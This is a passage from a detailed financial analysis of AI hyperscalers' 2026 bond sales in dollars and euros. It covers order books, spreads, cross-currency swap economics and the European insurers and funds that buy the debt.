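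By 4 August 2026, the hyperscalers made up nearly 5% of the dollar investment-grade index, up from about 2.9% in 2021. Their share of the euro index was 1.2%, up from about 0.1%. Their net bond supply for the year to that date was nearly $120bn in dollars and about €22bn in euros. These figures come from *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade*, a note from the asset manager PIMCO (Karoui, 2026).

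Even relative to the size of each market, dollar investors had to absorb at least twice as much as euro investors. The dollar figure is about 1.7% of a $7tn market, and the euro figure is 0.6% or 0.7% of a €3tn to €4tn market.

AI-related debt made up a much larger share of new bonds than of the bond indices. Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss's *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* cites Barclays data from June that put it at nearly 15% of new investment-grade bonds in the United States. Barclays also calculated that technology companies of all kinds accounted for nearly 40% of the year's bond sales, excluding financial companies, according to Bloomberg's *AI Bond Binge Overwhelms Wall Street, Pushes Alphabet Abroad*. Scott Schulte of Barclays thought the 15% was less worrying than it looked, because AI debt was still a very small part of the indices. But a manager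 with new money to invest would have found AI debt hard to avoid.

The bonds also had unusually long maturities. In *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*, TwentyFour Asset Management calculates that 41% of the debt the hyperscalers sold in 2025 and 2026 runs for more than 15 years, compared with 16% of a broad index of US corporate bonds. Buyers of thirty- and forty-year bonds could therefore have had all the Amazon debt they wanted while buyers of five-year bonds still wanted more.

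Borrowing did become more expensive, but Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle still sold about $194bn of bonds in 2026 up to 7 July, 79% more than in all of 2025, according to Murugaboopathy's (2026) analysis of LSEG data for Reuters. About a third of this was in currencies other than the dollar. By early June, the hyperscalers had raised $107bn at home and the equivalent of $62bn abroad, according to CreditSights figures in GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids*. Amazon's $25bn in July makes up the rest of the $194bn.

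The table shows how the four companies' median spreads over risk-free rates changed, according to Murugaboopathy.

| Maturity | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 basis points | 40 basis points |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 basis points | 60 basis points |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 basis points | 118 basis points |

An increase of about ten basis points is too small to suggest that the dollar bond market had run out of room. The median new-issue premium rose more sharply, from 2.25 to 12 basis points, although the latest figure comes from a single Amazon sale.

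Murugaboopathy also finds that 78 of 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 were trading at higher yields on 28 July than on the day of sale, with a median increase of about 22 basis points. Part of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI, because bond yields also go up when interest rates rise generally.

Karoui offers a better test by comparing euro and dollar bonds from the same companies, Amazon and Alphabet, whose risk of default is practically the same in both currencies. Between March and August 2026, the spreads on their euro bonds did better than those on comparable dollar bonds. The cause must lie in the markets rather than the companies, and Karoui attributes it to the much larger supply of dollar bonds. But the euro corporate market as a whole also did slightly better than the dollar one, so the hyperscalers' own supply may explain only part of the gap.

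Average spreads across the dollar investment-grade market were near their recent lows. Investors evidently had dollars to lend to companies, but they wanted higher spreads to lend to hyperscalers.

### Amazon's dollar sale of 7 July 2026

Amazon returned to the dollar market less than four months after its record sale in March, selling eight tranches of bonds with maturities of three to forty years. Bank of America called the new sale a "surprise". It brought Amazon's bond sales for the year to $92bn, more than Alphabet, Meta or Oracle had sold.

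Orders for Amazon's bonds peaked at $62bn, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). The banks then lowered the spread on the longest tranche, due in 2066, by 0.2 percentage points to about 1.25 points over US Treasuries. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that orders fell to about $41bn as the banks trimmed the spreads.

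Some accounts give July's cover ratio as 2.5, using peak orders of $62bn for the $25bn on sale, and others as 1.6, using final orders of $41bn. Both are correct, but some comparisons with March mix peak and final ratios. Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*, compares July's peak ratio of 2.5 with 3.2 for March, which makes the decline look mild. The 3.2 is March's final ratio, from orders of about $119bn, according to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*. Murugaboopathy exaggerates the decline by comparing 3.4 for March with July's final ratio of 1.6. The 3.4 matches March's orders of about $126bn before the final pricing, which Treasury & Risk (2026) reports. On a consistent basis, the ratio fell from 3.4 to 2.5 at the peak and from 3.2 to 1.6 at the end.

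Only about 6% of the orders disappeared between the peak and the final count in March, compared with a third in July. The banks seem to have gone about as far as they could in July, because if another cut of 20 basis points had driven away as many orders again, Amazon would have had $20bn of orders for $25bn of bonds.

Even so, Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds, according to Gerut. An extra 20 basis points on the whole $25bn would have cost $50m a year, which is trivial for a company of Amazon's size.

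The effect on bonds that investors already held was larger. Spreads on hyperscaler bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day. Sage Advisory, an investment firm quoted by Murugaboopathy, calculated that the sale widened the spread on a 30-year bond Amazon had sold earlier in the year by about 20 basis points. Spreads would widen like this if investors were selling old bonds to make room for new ones. Sage also observed that spreads had widened with each very large sale, then settled and partly recovered, which suggests that investors needed time to absorb the bonds.

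Bank of America thought investors were "pushing back". It called the sale the weakest by any hyperscaler since Meta's $30bn sale in October 2025, and expected it to add to uncertainty about how much more debt was coming. But it didn't consider the pushback very significant, because investors mostly expected the heavy spending and demand was still strong. The comparison with Meta is somewhat reassuring, because the enormous orders of February and March 2026 came only a few months after that sale.

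One investor told GlobalCapital that the more bonds the hyperscalers sold, the less urgency buyers felt about each sale. Another said that buyers were increasingly willing to wait for cheaper bonds, which implies that they still had money to invest.

Amazon indicated that the sale completed its dollar funding for 2026, according to Transport Topics. SiliconANGLE reports that Amazon planned no further borrowing in any currency that year, which can't be right because the company sold sterling bonds in September.

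### Why the dollar market was not full

The trouble in the dollar market mostly came after the companies had borrowed in euros, which suggests that a lack of room there did not drive them to Europe. Alphabet and Amazon had sold €36.75bn of euro bonds before 7 July 2026, or 71% of the hyperscalers' euro bond sales between April 2025 and November 2026.

The companies also turned to other currencies when dollar investors wanted more of their bonds. In February 2026, Alphabet increased a dollar sale from $15bn to $20bn while already planning its first sales in sterling and Swiss francs, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). In March, Amazon raised $37bn in dollars, more than the $25bn to $30bn it had planned, the day before its euro sale.

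According to Cyprus Mail (2025), investors and bankers in September 2025 expected US companies' record borrowing in euros to continue because borrowing costs were lower, currency markets were favorable and investors were moving away from the dollar. They did not cite a shortage of dollar lenders as a reason.

The bankers closest to the sales didn't think the market was full either. Teddy Hodgson of Morgan Stanley told Bloomberg in May 2026 that none of the companies had exhausted the US market, though they might saturate it if they sold bonds only there. At the end of June, Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss still found "no signs of saturation".

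Borrowing conditions worsened in July, and not just for Amazon. Alphabet raised its spending forecast to as much as $205bn, and investors became less willing to buy the debt that would fund it. A company linked to the asset manager BlackRock sold $12.5bn of bonds for a Meta data centre in Texas, unusually at the same spread its banks had first offered. Alphabet therefore began its dollar sale on 6 August with premiums of up to 40 basis points over its existing bonds, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Its forty-year bonds were first offered at about 1.55 percentage points over Treasuries, slightly more than Amazon's a month earlier. Orders peaked at about $115bn, and Alphabet raised $25bn, the most it had been considering, according to Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs* (2026).

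No hyperscaler sold dollar bonds for nearly three months after that. Then Microsoft, Oracle and Meta raised $50bn between them in four working days, from 29 October to 3 November.

Microsoft's $25bn bond sale was its first in the United States in more than nine years. The day before, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had told investors that the company would seek outside funding when it was attractive to do so, according to Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*. Investors placed orders worth $115bn, and the banks cut spreads by up to 30 basis points, Söderlund (2026) reports in *Storslam för Microsoft*. It is not clear whether investors withdrew any of those orders before the final pricing.

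Microsoft is a poor guide to the others, though. It is one of only two US companies with the top rating from both Moody's and S&P, and it had sold no new bonds since 2017. Söderlund quotes a fund manager who described the market as open, but not to everyone. Still, Oracle raised $10bn a few days later with a far lower credit rating.

Meta had sold dollar bonds as recently as April, so its return is better evidence of investors' appetite for a regular borrower's debt. It raised $15bn in five tranches, including five-year notes at 5.85%, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). Orders peaked at $58bn, or 3.9 times the sale, as 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026) reports. That ratio was about average for the year's big technology bond sales.

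| Dollar sale in 2026 | Amount | Highest reported orders | Cover ratio | Source for orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, March | $37bn | about $126bn | 3.4 | Treasury & Risk |
| Meta, April | $25bn | $96bn | 3.8 | 金融界 |
| Amazon, July | $25bn | $62bn | 2.5 | Transport Topics |
| Alphabet, August | $25bn | about $115bn | 4.6 | Channel Insider |
| Microsoft, October | $25bn | $115bn | 4.6 | Söderlund |
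| Meta, November | $15bn | $58bn | 3.9 | 金融界 |

Amazon's July sale was the weak one, and it ended before most of the articles about a shortage of dollars appeared.

### Was the limit one of price or of quantity?

A bond market has reached a limit of quantity when a company can't sell the bonds it wants to at any yield it could reasonably pay. It has reached a limit of price when the company can sell them, but only at a higher yield than before.

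Meta's two sales suggest that dollar investors still had money to lend but charged much more for it. At their peak, orders covered the bonds on offer almost the same number of times in April and November, but in November Meta paid 2.2 percentage points over Treasuries on its thirty-year bonds, nearly 0.9 points more than in April. That increase adds about $9m a year in interest on every $1bn of thirty-year bonds, or about $270m by the time they mature.

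Not all of the increase comes from an excess of AI debt. Meta had just reported its first negative free cash flow in more than a decade and planned to sell up to $97.5bn of shares. Five days earlier, Microsoft had paid only 0.95 percentage points over Treasuries to borrow for thirty years (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*). Investors were judging the companies individually, whereas a market that was simply full would have treated them more alike.

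The totals are also evidence that the companies had not reached a limit on how much they could borrow in dollars. Atkins counts $182bn of dollar bonds from the five hyperscalers in 2026 by the end of October, compared with $93.3bn in 2025 and less than $17bn in 2024. November sales by Oracle and Meta bring the 2026 total to $207bn. The companies also sold about $93bn of bonds in other currencies, so roughly 70% of the money they raised was in dollars.

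Together that makes about $300bn. In July, Goldman Sachs had expected around $250bn for the year, according to Murugaboopathy. Investors bought about $50bn more than that, much of it after the supposed shortage. Nvidia, SpaceX and the software company Salesforce also raised $25bn each in the dollar market, and the media company Skydance raised $30bn.

Borrowing costs can rise until they limit how much companies borrow, because at some point a data centre won't earn enough to cover the interest. Goldman expects the hyperscalers to sell $400bn of bonds in 2027, and thinks saturation will restrict them more as sales speed up. It is therefore more plausible that dollar funding will run short later than that it had already run short in July 2026.

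### Why go abroad before you have to?

The bankers who arrange these sales say they are meant to keep the dollar market from filling up. John Servidea of JPMorgan told Bahceli that raising money abroad lets the companies leave longer gaps between dollar sales. He also told Bloomberg that a mix of currencies helps preserve "scarcity value in the US market".

Investors who expect Amazon to sell more dollar bonds in three months have little reason to accept a low spread today, and the next sale could leave them with a loss on the bonds they buy now. Stuart Chilvers, a fund manager at Rathbones, told Bloomberg that investors always worry about "another deal around the corner". A company that has just raised €9bn in Europe can more easily promise to stay out of the dollar market for a while.

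By May, only about 55% of Alphabet's bond debt was in dollars, according to Bloomberg. In August, six months after its previous dollar sale, the company told bond dealers that it planned to sell dollar debt twice a year. Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion* (2026) describes the plan as a response to concerns about a steady supply of technology bonds.

The cover ratios give the theory some support. Demand was weak when Amazon returned after four months and strong when Alphabet returned after six. But Alphabet's very successful February sale came only three months after its previous one, so the gap between sales can't be the whole explanation. Bloomberg also reports that bankers, who earn fees in every currency, were urging technology executives to borrow abroad.

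Borrowing abroad relieves the dollar market only to the extent that different investors buy the bonds. A global fund that has reached its limit on Amazon debt may be unable to buy Amazon's euro bonds either. A European fund that holds only euro bonds had no Amazon debt before March 2026, so its full limit was available. The better performance of the euro bonds in Karoui's comparison suggests that the two groups of buyers are at least partly separate. If so, borrowing abroad relieved the dollar market considerably, because the hyperscalers' dollar bond sales in 2026 would have been about 45% larger if they had raised all of that money at home.

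Borrowing in other markets early also has an advantage. Hodgson told Bloomberg that there was "a bit of game theory" in the companies' choices, because a company that relied only on dollars might find, once that market was saturated, that its rivals had already built up lenders around the world. Having several markets also helps when one shuts, as the US market did just before Amazon's March sale, especially for a company that borrows every few months rather than every few years.

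Meta's borrowing shows the shift most clearly. In April it raised $25bn, all in dollars. In November it planned to raise about $20bn in dollars and euros, and ended up raising $15bn and €9bn, again about $25bn in total. Meta may have wanted to avoid selling too much debt to dollar investors, or euro investors may have offered it better terms.

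## Is it cheaper to borrow in euros?

Interest rates are lower on euro bonds than on dollar bonds. Winnie Cisar of the research firm CreditSights told Marketplace in November 2026 that rates on some corporate debt were more than 1.5 percentage points lower in Europe than in the United States. In its two bond sales that week, Meta agreed to pay 5.85% on its five-year dollar notes and 4.3% on its shortest euro notes, due in 2031. That gap of 1.55 percentage points is worth $15.5m a year on every $1bn borrowed.

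The two notes are not perfectly comparable. Rijo's estimate of the total interest on the euro notes implies that they fall due in February 2031, about nine months before the dollar notes, and longer loans usually cost more. US corporate bonds also normally pay half the coupon every six months, while Meta's euro notes pay once a year. Investors can reinvest interest that arrives early, so 5.85% paid in two instalments is worth about as much as 5.94% paid once a year. These two differences work in opposite directions, and the gap stays at about 1.5 points. Rijo reports that Meta's other dollar notes also have higher coupons than their euro equivalents.

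Part of such a gap comes from market interest rates rather than the borrower. AIB's *Daily Comment* (2026), a market note from an Irish bank, put the five-year swap rate at 3.90% in dollars and 2.87% in euros on 1 April 2026. A company that paid the same spread over both rates would have paid about one percentage point less in euros. Any further saving would have to come from a smaller spread in euros, if European investors would lend to the company for less extra yield than American investors.

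### Why a lower interest rate may save nothing

A company that borrows euros has to repay euros, and it doesn't know what they will cost. It can remove that risk with a forward contract, which sets the price now for euros delivered later. But the price in that contract cancels the saving from the lower interest rate.

Suppose that one-year interest rates are 3% in euros and 4% in dollars, and that a euro costs $1.16. A company borrows €100m and exchanges it for $116m. In a year it will owe €103m. If it could fix today's price of $1.16 for those euros, it would repay $119.5m and would have borrowed dollars at 3%. Traders would then borrow euros, exchange them for dollars, lend the dollars at 4% and keep the difference. Their demand for euros to be delivered in a year would push the forward price up to about $1.1713, where the profit disappears. At that price the €103m costs $120.64m, which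 is 4% more than the $116m the company started with.

Economists call this relationship covered interest parity. When it holds, a company that fixes its exchange rate in advance pays the dollar interest rate whichever currency it borrows. The one-point gap in general interest rates then saves it nothing, so borrowing in euros is cheaper only if the spread is lower.

Since the 2008 financial crisis, covered interest parity has held only approximately. Banks could in principle close any gap by trading, but the trades take up space on their balance sheets, which regulation has made expensive. The cross-currency basis measures the gap that remains, which can add to the saving from a lower spread or cancel it.

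### If the company swaps the euros into dollars

A bond with nine years of coupons would need a series of forward contracts, but a single cross-currency swap does the same job. Amazon's euro notes due in 2035 illustrate the calculation, though Amazon has not said whether it swapped them. MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026) gives a dollar total for the March sale which implies that the €14.5bn was worth $16.8bn, or about $1.16 per euro.

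For €1bn of the notes, ignoring fees and the small discount to face value, Amazon starts by giving the €1bn to a bank and receiving $1.16bn. Each year the bank pays Amazon €37m, which Amazon passes on to its bondholders. In return, Amazon pays the bank interest on the $1.16bn, at a floating dollar rate plus a fixed margin. After nine years Amazon returns the $1.16bn and the bank returns the €1bn, which Amazon uses to repay the bondholders. Because the exchange rate is fixed in advance, the cost of the arrangement depends on the margin.

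The floating dollar rate is SOFR, the rate on overnight loans secured by US government bonds. In a standard cross-currency swap, one side pays SOFR on the dollars, and the other pays the floating euro rate plus the basis, b, on the euros. Amazon owes its bondholders the mid-swap rate, which is by definition a fair exchange for the floating euro rate, plus a spread, s, of 83 basis points. The standard euro payment therefore falls short of what Amazon owes by s − b. The bank will cover the shortfall if Amazon pays it the same value in dollars.

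One basis point a year in euros is worth slightly more than one in dollars, after conversion at today's exchange rate, because euro interest rates are lower and future payments are therefore discounted less. The conversion factor, c, is the value today of €1 a year for nine years, divided by the value today of $1 a year for nine years. The euro payments are worth €7.82 at a swap rate of 2.9%, and the dollar payments are worth $7.47 at about 3.9%, so c is roughly 1.05.

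The approximate cost in dollars is then:

SOFR + c × (s − b)

If the basis is zero, Amazon pays SOFR plus about 87 basis points (1.05 × 83). A negative basis means the bank pays less than the full euro rate, which it can do when many people want to turn euros into dollars. If the basis is −10 basis points, Amazon's margin over SOFR rises to about 98 basis points (1.05 × 93).

Amazon's dollar notes due in 2036 are the closest comparison, but banks price dollar bonds against US Treasuries rather than SOFR. Treasuries yield more than SOFR swaps. *Rates Outlook for 2026* puts the difference at 40 basis points for ten-year maturities, and at 50 on average over the preceding year. If the difference is 40 basis points, a margin of 87 over SOFR equals 47 over Treasuries. Swapped euros were cheaper for Amazon if its ten-year dollar notes paid more than 47 basis points over Treasuries.

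The table shows the same calculation for three values of the basis. Its last column assumes that the dollar notes paid 75 basis points over Treasuries, or 115 over SOFR.

| Cross-currency basis | Cost of the swapped euro notes | Break-even spread on the dollar notes | Saving if the dollar notes paid 75 over Treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 basis points | SOFR + 98 | Treasuries + 58 | 17 basis points |
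| 0 | SOFR + 87 | Treasuries + 47 | 28 basis points |
| +10 basis points | SOFR + 77 | Treasuries + 37 | 38 basis points |

The true saving was probably slightly smaller, because the dollar notes run for a year longer, which by itself justifies a higher spread. Each extra year of maturity adds only about three basis points to the median spreads that Reuters calculated for hyperscalers' bonds.

The choice of euro floating rate may matter more. The mid-swap rate for euro bonds is based on Euribor, the rate at which banks lend to one another for several months, whereas cross-currency swaps now usually use an overnight rate. Euribor is normally higher, so Amazon's spread over the overnight rate was more than 83 basis points. If the basis were zero, a gap of about 27 basis points between the two euro rates would eliminate the saving.

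Even if Amazon saved the full 28 basis points on every tranche of the €14.5bn, it would gain only about $47m a year, compared with operating cash flow of $168.3bn. The general gap of one percentage point would be worth about $168m a year on the same sum, but the swap removes it.

Meta may have had more to gain. If the gap in general interest rates was still about one percentage point in November, roughly half a point of the difference between its coupons came from a lower spread in euros. Meta would keep most of that saving after a swap. But interest rates had moved a good deal since the spring, so this is a rough guess.

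### If the company keeps the euros

The swap calculation may not apply to most of the money. Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas, a bank that led sales for both Alphabet and Amazon, told Bahceli in June 2026 that these companies were mainly keeping the funds in the currency they raised. A company that does this pays the lower euro coupon but takes on the risk that the euro will rise.

Euro revenue offsets that risk. Suppose a company borrows €1bn at 3.7% when a euro costs $1.16, and has €500m a year left over from its European business. If the euro rises by 10%, to $1.276, the debt grows by $116m and the yearly interest by about $4m. But the €500m is worth $638m instead of $580m, and the extra $58m a year makes up for the larger debt within about two years. If the euro falls by 10%, the company loses $58m a year on its European income, but its debt shrinks by $116m.

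A company with no European income would bear the whole $116m. John Bai, a finance professor at Northeastern University, told Marketplace that a company that takes in a lot of euros has good reason to borrow them, because it can repay the debt without converting currency.

The euro fell after Amazon's sale. Marketplace valued Alphabet's €6bn in early November at about $6.7bn, or about $1.12 per euro. At that rate, Amazon's €14.5bn of notes came to $16.2bn, down from $16.8bn in March. If Amazon had left them unswapped, it would owe about $600m less in dollars, several times what the lower coupons could have saved it by then. Its European sales would also be worth less in dollars.

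A coupon one percentage point lower saves $11.6m a year on every €1bn borrowed, or about $104m over nine years. A 9% rise in the euro by 2035, to just under $1.27, would add the same amount to the cost of repaying the notes. The nine-year forward exchange rate would also be roughly that high if euro and dollar interest rates were 3% and 4%. The lower coupon in effect pays the borrower for taking the risk that the euro will rise by about 1% a year.

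European revenue doesn't make this payment a free gain. A company that repays its bonds out of euro income never has to buy euros at the higher price, but it gives up the extra dollars that income would have brought. Its result is steadier, but it comes out ahead only if the euro rises by less than the forward price implies. Exchange rates often move differently from forward prices, so the gain or loss can be large.

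A company building in Germany can pay its builders with the euros it borrows, without exchanging them. But it has to repay the debt years later, and it needs euro revenue to do that without exchange-rate risk. A company with enough European revenue could sell the borrowed euros for dollars immediately, spend the dollars in Texas and still be protected.

Alphabet has at least some of both. The ECB's *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026) links Alphabet's 2025 bonds to plans to invest €5.5bn in Germany through 2029 and €5bn in Belgium through 2027, and to further investment in France and the Nordic countries. The German and Belgian plans total €10.5bn, about four-fifths of the €13.25bn Alphabet borrowed in euros in 2025.

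But by November 2026 Alphabet had borrowed €28.25bn, and the two plans would use less than two-fifths of that. The rest could pay for other European projects and running costs, or for spending elsewhere. Amazon's sale is even harder to match with European spending, because IFR linked it to the company's investment in OpenAI, an American firm. Baratta, who was close to the sales, said "mainly", which leaves room for exceptions, and the ECB describes such bonds as "sometimes swapped back into US dollars". Neither Baratta nor the ECB gives an amount.

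### What researchers have found

Whether it is cheaper to borrow in euros can depend on whether a company counts the cost of protecting itself against exchange rate changes. *Reverse Yankee bonds* (Domenech Palacios, Jančoková and Tomov, 2025) compares borrowing costs with and without that protection, using data on 6,212 bonds from US companies that borrowed in both currencies.

For each month, the researchers estimated how much of a bond's spread was due to its currency, after allowing for the company, maturity and credit rating. They did this because companies may sell different kinds of bonds in each currency, which could distort a comparison of average yields. Adding the gap in general interest rates to this estimate gives the cost of borrowing in euros without protection against exchange-rate changes. Adding the cross-currency basis instead gives the cost with that protection.

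Borrowing in euros had historically been cheaper than borrowing in dollars for companies that did not hedge against exchange-rate changes. Once hedging was included, euros were slightly more expensive on average, so US companies had no financial reason to borrow euros and swap them into dollars. The unhedged advantage of euros grew by about 50 basis points in 2024, mainly because euro interest rates fell. The hedged cost of euros improved by only 10 basis points relative to dollars, and dollars were still cheaper.

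Companies still responded to both measures. When borrowing in euros became 10 basis points cheaper relative to borrowing in dollars, the euro's share of US companies' bond sales rose by about half a percentage point, mostly in the first two months. A change of the same size in either cost had a similar effect, but the cost without protection varied much more. It explained up to 40% of the changes in the euro's share over six months, compared with less than 20% for the cost with protection. The cross-currency basis alone explained only 4%.

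These results fit Baratta's account. If companies swapped nearly everything into dollars, they would have little reason to follow an interest rate gap that the swap removes. But Liao (2017), in *Credit Migration and Covered Interest Rate Parity*, searched the annual reports of large US companies in the S&P 500 and found that around 40% had recently issued foreign debt with currency protection.

One of them was AT&T, the US telephone company. In November 2014 its fifteen-year bonds paid a spread of 203 basis points in dollars and only 129 in euros, although the same company stood behind both. It sold €800m of fifteen-year euro bonds and used swaps to fix the cost in dollars. Liao estimates that a 10% move in the dollar could have wiped out a third of AT&T's annual profit if it had left all its foreign debt unprotected. (The paper describes a rise in the dollar, but that would make euro debt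 cheaper to repay. The danger is a fall.)

The cost of swapping euros into dollars usually cancels most of a 74-basis-point saving on the spread. Liao compared more than 35,000 bonds in seven currencies between 2004 and 2016. Before the financial crisis, companies paid almost the same spread in every currency, within about 10 basis points. By 2016, the gap between euro and dollar spreads had exceeded 70 basis points. The cross-currency basis had a 77% correlation with this gap, and as the gap widened, swapping euros into dollars became more expensive. When the spread gap and the basis both exceeded 20 basis points, the net saving was only about a quarter of either one.

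Liao's explanation is that companies reduce the saving by taking advantage of it. Suppose the ECB buys corporate bonds and drives down spreads in euros. American companies respond by selling bonds in euros and swapping the money into dollars. The banks on the other side of the swaps have limited room on their balance sheets, so they charge more as demand grows, and the basis becomes more negative. Meanwhile, the new bonds push euro spreads back up. Companies stop when the remaining saving is too small to be worth the effort.

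Large borrowers should therefore find it harder than small ones to profit from swaps. AT&T needed a swap for €800m. Amazon raised eighteen times as much in a single day, and its banks probably could not have swapped all of it without moving the price against the company, a problem that borrowers avoid if they keep the euros.

The saving also varies over time. In the published version of *Credit migration and covered interest rate parity*, Liao (2020) finds that the difference in borrowing costs after currency protection explains up to a third of the variation in where companies borrow. That is more than the ECB economists found, but Liao studied several currencies and an earlier period.

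The ECB economists' data stop at the end of 2024, before any of the hyperscalers' recent euro sales. ING's *Why eurozone capital markets offer an advantage to tech firms* (2025), published that October, reports that spreads in euros had since fallen relative to those in dollars while currency protection remained cheap, so US companies could save money even after swapping. ING suggested this might be because geopolitical events had made investors keener on European bonds.

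The saving from borrowing in euros shrank during 2026. In January, ING still expected it to continue (*USD Credit Supply Update*, 2026), and Rahill and Leleux (2026) cited it again in April in *US Dollar Credit Supply*. In the June edition of the update, ING thought the saving had shrunk slightly because spreads on dollar bonds had fallen. A month later, ING found that the saving depended more on the company and the maturity. ING arranges bond sales, so it has no obvious reason to play down the benefits of selling more bonds.

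### How much of the 2026 borrowing does cost explain?

Lower interest rates made euros attractive, but they can't explain why the hyperscalers suddenly turned to euro bonds. Borrowing in euros without hedging the currency risk had been cheaper for years, yet these companies sold hardly any euro bonds between 2013 and 2025. Their need for money changed far more than the cost of borrowing in euros did.

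Euro bonds went from none of the hyperscalers' borrowing in 2024 to about 14% in 2025. ECB economists estimate that a change of 10 basis points in relative cost moves the euro's share by half a percentage point. At that rate, euros would have to become 2.8 percentage points cheaper to cause a 14-point shift. They became half a point cheaper in 2024, enough to raise the share by about 2.5 points. Cost could have played a bigger role, since the estimate is an average for all investment-grade US companies and a single large sale can greatly change one company's share. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about five for cost to explain the whole shift.

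The timing of the borrowing in 2026 also fits poorly with the idea that companies were drawn by lower euro rates. AIB's figures imply that the gap between five-year dollar and euro swap rates narrowed from 1.17 points at the end of 2025 to 1.03 points three months later. Yet by Rahill and Leleux's count, US companies outside finance sold over 80% more euro bonds in that quarter than a year earlier. Amazon's record sale accounts for most of the increase. Alphabet then borrowed €9bn in May, shortly before ING noticed that the saving from swaps was shrinking.

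JPMorgan's John Servidea told Bahceli that borrowing abroad was in some cases cheaper than in dollars, "or at least similar". MUFG lists the benefits to Amazon as more demand, a wider range of investors and some protection from swings in the dollar, and doesn't mention a lower rate. ING (2026) concludes that technology companies sell bonds outside the United States and the EU, in countries such as Britain and Japan, mainly to reach several pools of investors, though relative costs also matter. Duquerroy and her colleagues at the ECB also treat lower costs as one motive among several.

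But reaching more investors is partly a way of saving money. The comparison between Amazon's euro and dollar notes uses the price at which it sold $37bn of dollar bonds. If it had tried to raise the other $16.8bn in dollars as well, it would probably have had to offer a higher yield on all its dollar bonds. An extra 13 basis points on the $37bn alone would have cost $48m a year, about as much as the euro notes saved by the most direct estimate. Amazon could therefore have been right to sell bonds in euros even if, after a swap, they cost the same as its dollar bonds.

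## Who lends to these companies in Europe, and what do they ask in return?

Selling bonds in euros let the companies borrow from European insurers, pension funds and bond funds that had lent them little before. Duquerroy and colleagues found that hyperscalers' bonds accounted for 15% of the increase in domestic investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, with strong demand from insurers and pension funds.

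That is far more than hyperscalers' share of the euro indices, which was about 1% in August. The 15% is a share of one year's growth, while an index counts every bond outstanding. Alphabet and Amazon sold €27.75bn of euro bonds in those twelve months, and more than half of that came from a single Amazon sale in the final month. Without that sale, and with everything else in the same proportions, the 15% would have been about 8%.

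### Why insurers, pension funds and bond funds buy

Insurers and pension funds owe money decades from now, and the amount they need today to cover it depends on interest rates. An insurer that must pay €1m in thirty years needs about €308,000 now if it can earn 4% a year, but €412,000 if it can earn only 3%. When rates fall, the long bonds an insurer owns rise in price and provide much of the extra money it needs, whereas a five-year bond would gain too little.

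European companies sell few bonds this long, so investors who want them usually buy government debt. Duquerroy and colleagues suggest that these investors may see hyperscaler bonds as an alternative to some safe-haven assets. Hyperscaler bonds also pay more, with Alphabet's 19-year notes of November 2026 yielding about 1.7 percentage points more than Bunds. But they are an imperfect substitute, because frightened investors tend to buy Bunds and sell corporate bonds.

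The companies have supplied a good deal of this long-term debt. Notes due in 2045 or later made up €2.5bn of the €9bn that Alphabet sold in May, according to tranche sizes listed by Cleary Gottlieb. Meta's notes due in 2044 and 2065 came to €3.25bn, more than a third of its sale. Carlo De Luca of the investment firm Gamma Capital Markets told Morningstar that the companies had gone where there was a natural base of long-term investors. He said Alphabet and Amazon bonds are attractive because they are highly rated, easy to trade and available in many maturities.

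The hyperscalers' debt made up 1.2% of the euro index in August, so a €1bn fund that tracks the index would have held about €12m of it. Such funds have to hold the debt whatever the yield, so other investors have to bargain over the terms.

Nicolas Forest, chief investment officer of the asset manager Candriam, told Bahceli that he was buying the hyperscalers' euro bonds to add technology companies to his European holdings. Technology's share of Morningstar's index of euro corporate bonds is still small, though it rose from 3.97% at the end of 2025 to 4.82% by August 2026. US companies had been borrowing in the euro market for some time before Shreena Dasani of Neuberger Berman described it as "no longer purely European". They already made up 19.58% of the index at the start of 2026, and the new bonds raised that to only 20.12%.

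Buying Alphabet's debt may diversify a bond fund but leave its clients less diversified, because a pension fund with a global share portfolio already owns a lot of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. De Luca expects these companies' bonds to move more closely with AI shares if investors lose faith in the spending on data centres. David Zahn of the asset manager Franklin Templeton told Bahceli that any problems with AI would probably make bond markets outside the United States more volatile.

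### Orders and yields, sale by sale

Orders for Amazon's euro bonds in March 2026 peaked at roughly €28bn, or 1.9 times the €14.5bn on sale. This estimate subtracts about $126bn of peak orders for the dollar bonds from IFR's total of $158bn for both currencies. It uses peak dollar orders because subtracting the final orders of about $119bn would give €34bn. That would have broken the European record of €31bn, which the brewer AB InBev set in 2016 and, according to Ehsan, held until Meta's sale.

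Investors ordered just over €17bn of bonds in Alphabet's €6bn sale on 2 November, 2.8 times the amount on offer. Two days later, they ordered a record €53bn of Meta's bonds, 5.9 times the €9bn on sale. Both order totals are the highest reported, so final orders may have been lower.

The cover ratios are a poor measure of which company investors trusted most. Amazon had the lowest ratio of the three but paid the smallest spread over mid-swaps. It paid 83 basis points to borrow for nine years, while Alphabet paid 90 in its November sale to borrow for only six. Meta had the highest ratio and paid the largest spread.

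Duquerroy and colleagues found that demand for hyperscalers' euro bonds was strong until mid-2026, when cover ratios began to fall slightly. They regard this as a return to normal, because investors had come to expect a steady flow of long bonds and were reconsidering how much yield to ask for. The record orders for Meta's bonds in November don't necessarily contradict this view, because Meta offered much more yield.

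Each of the six euro sales included notes of about 18 to 20 years, which makes a fair comparison possible.

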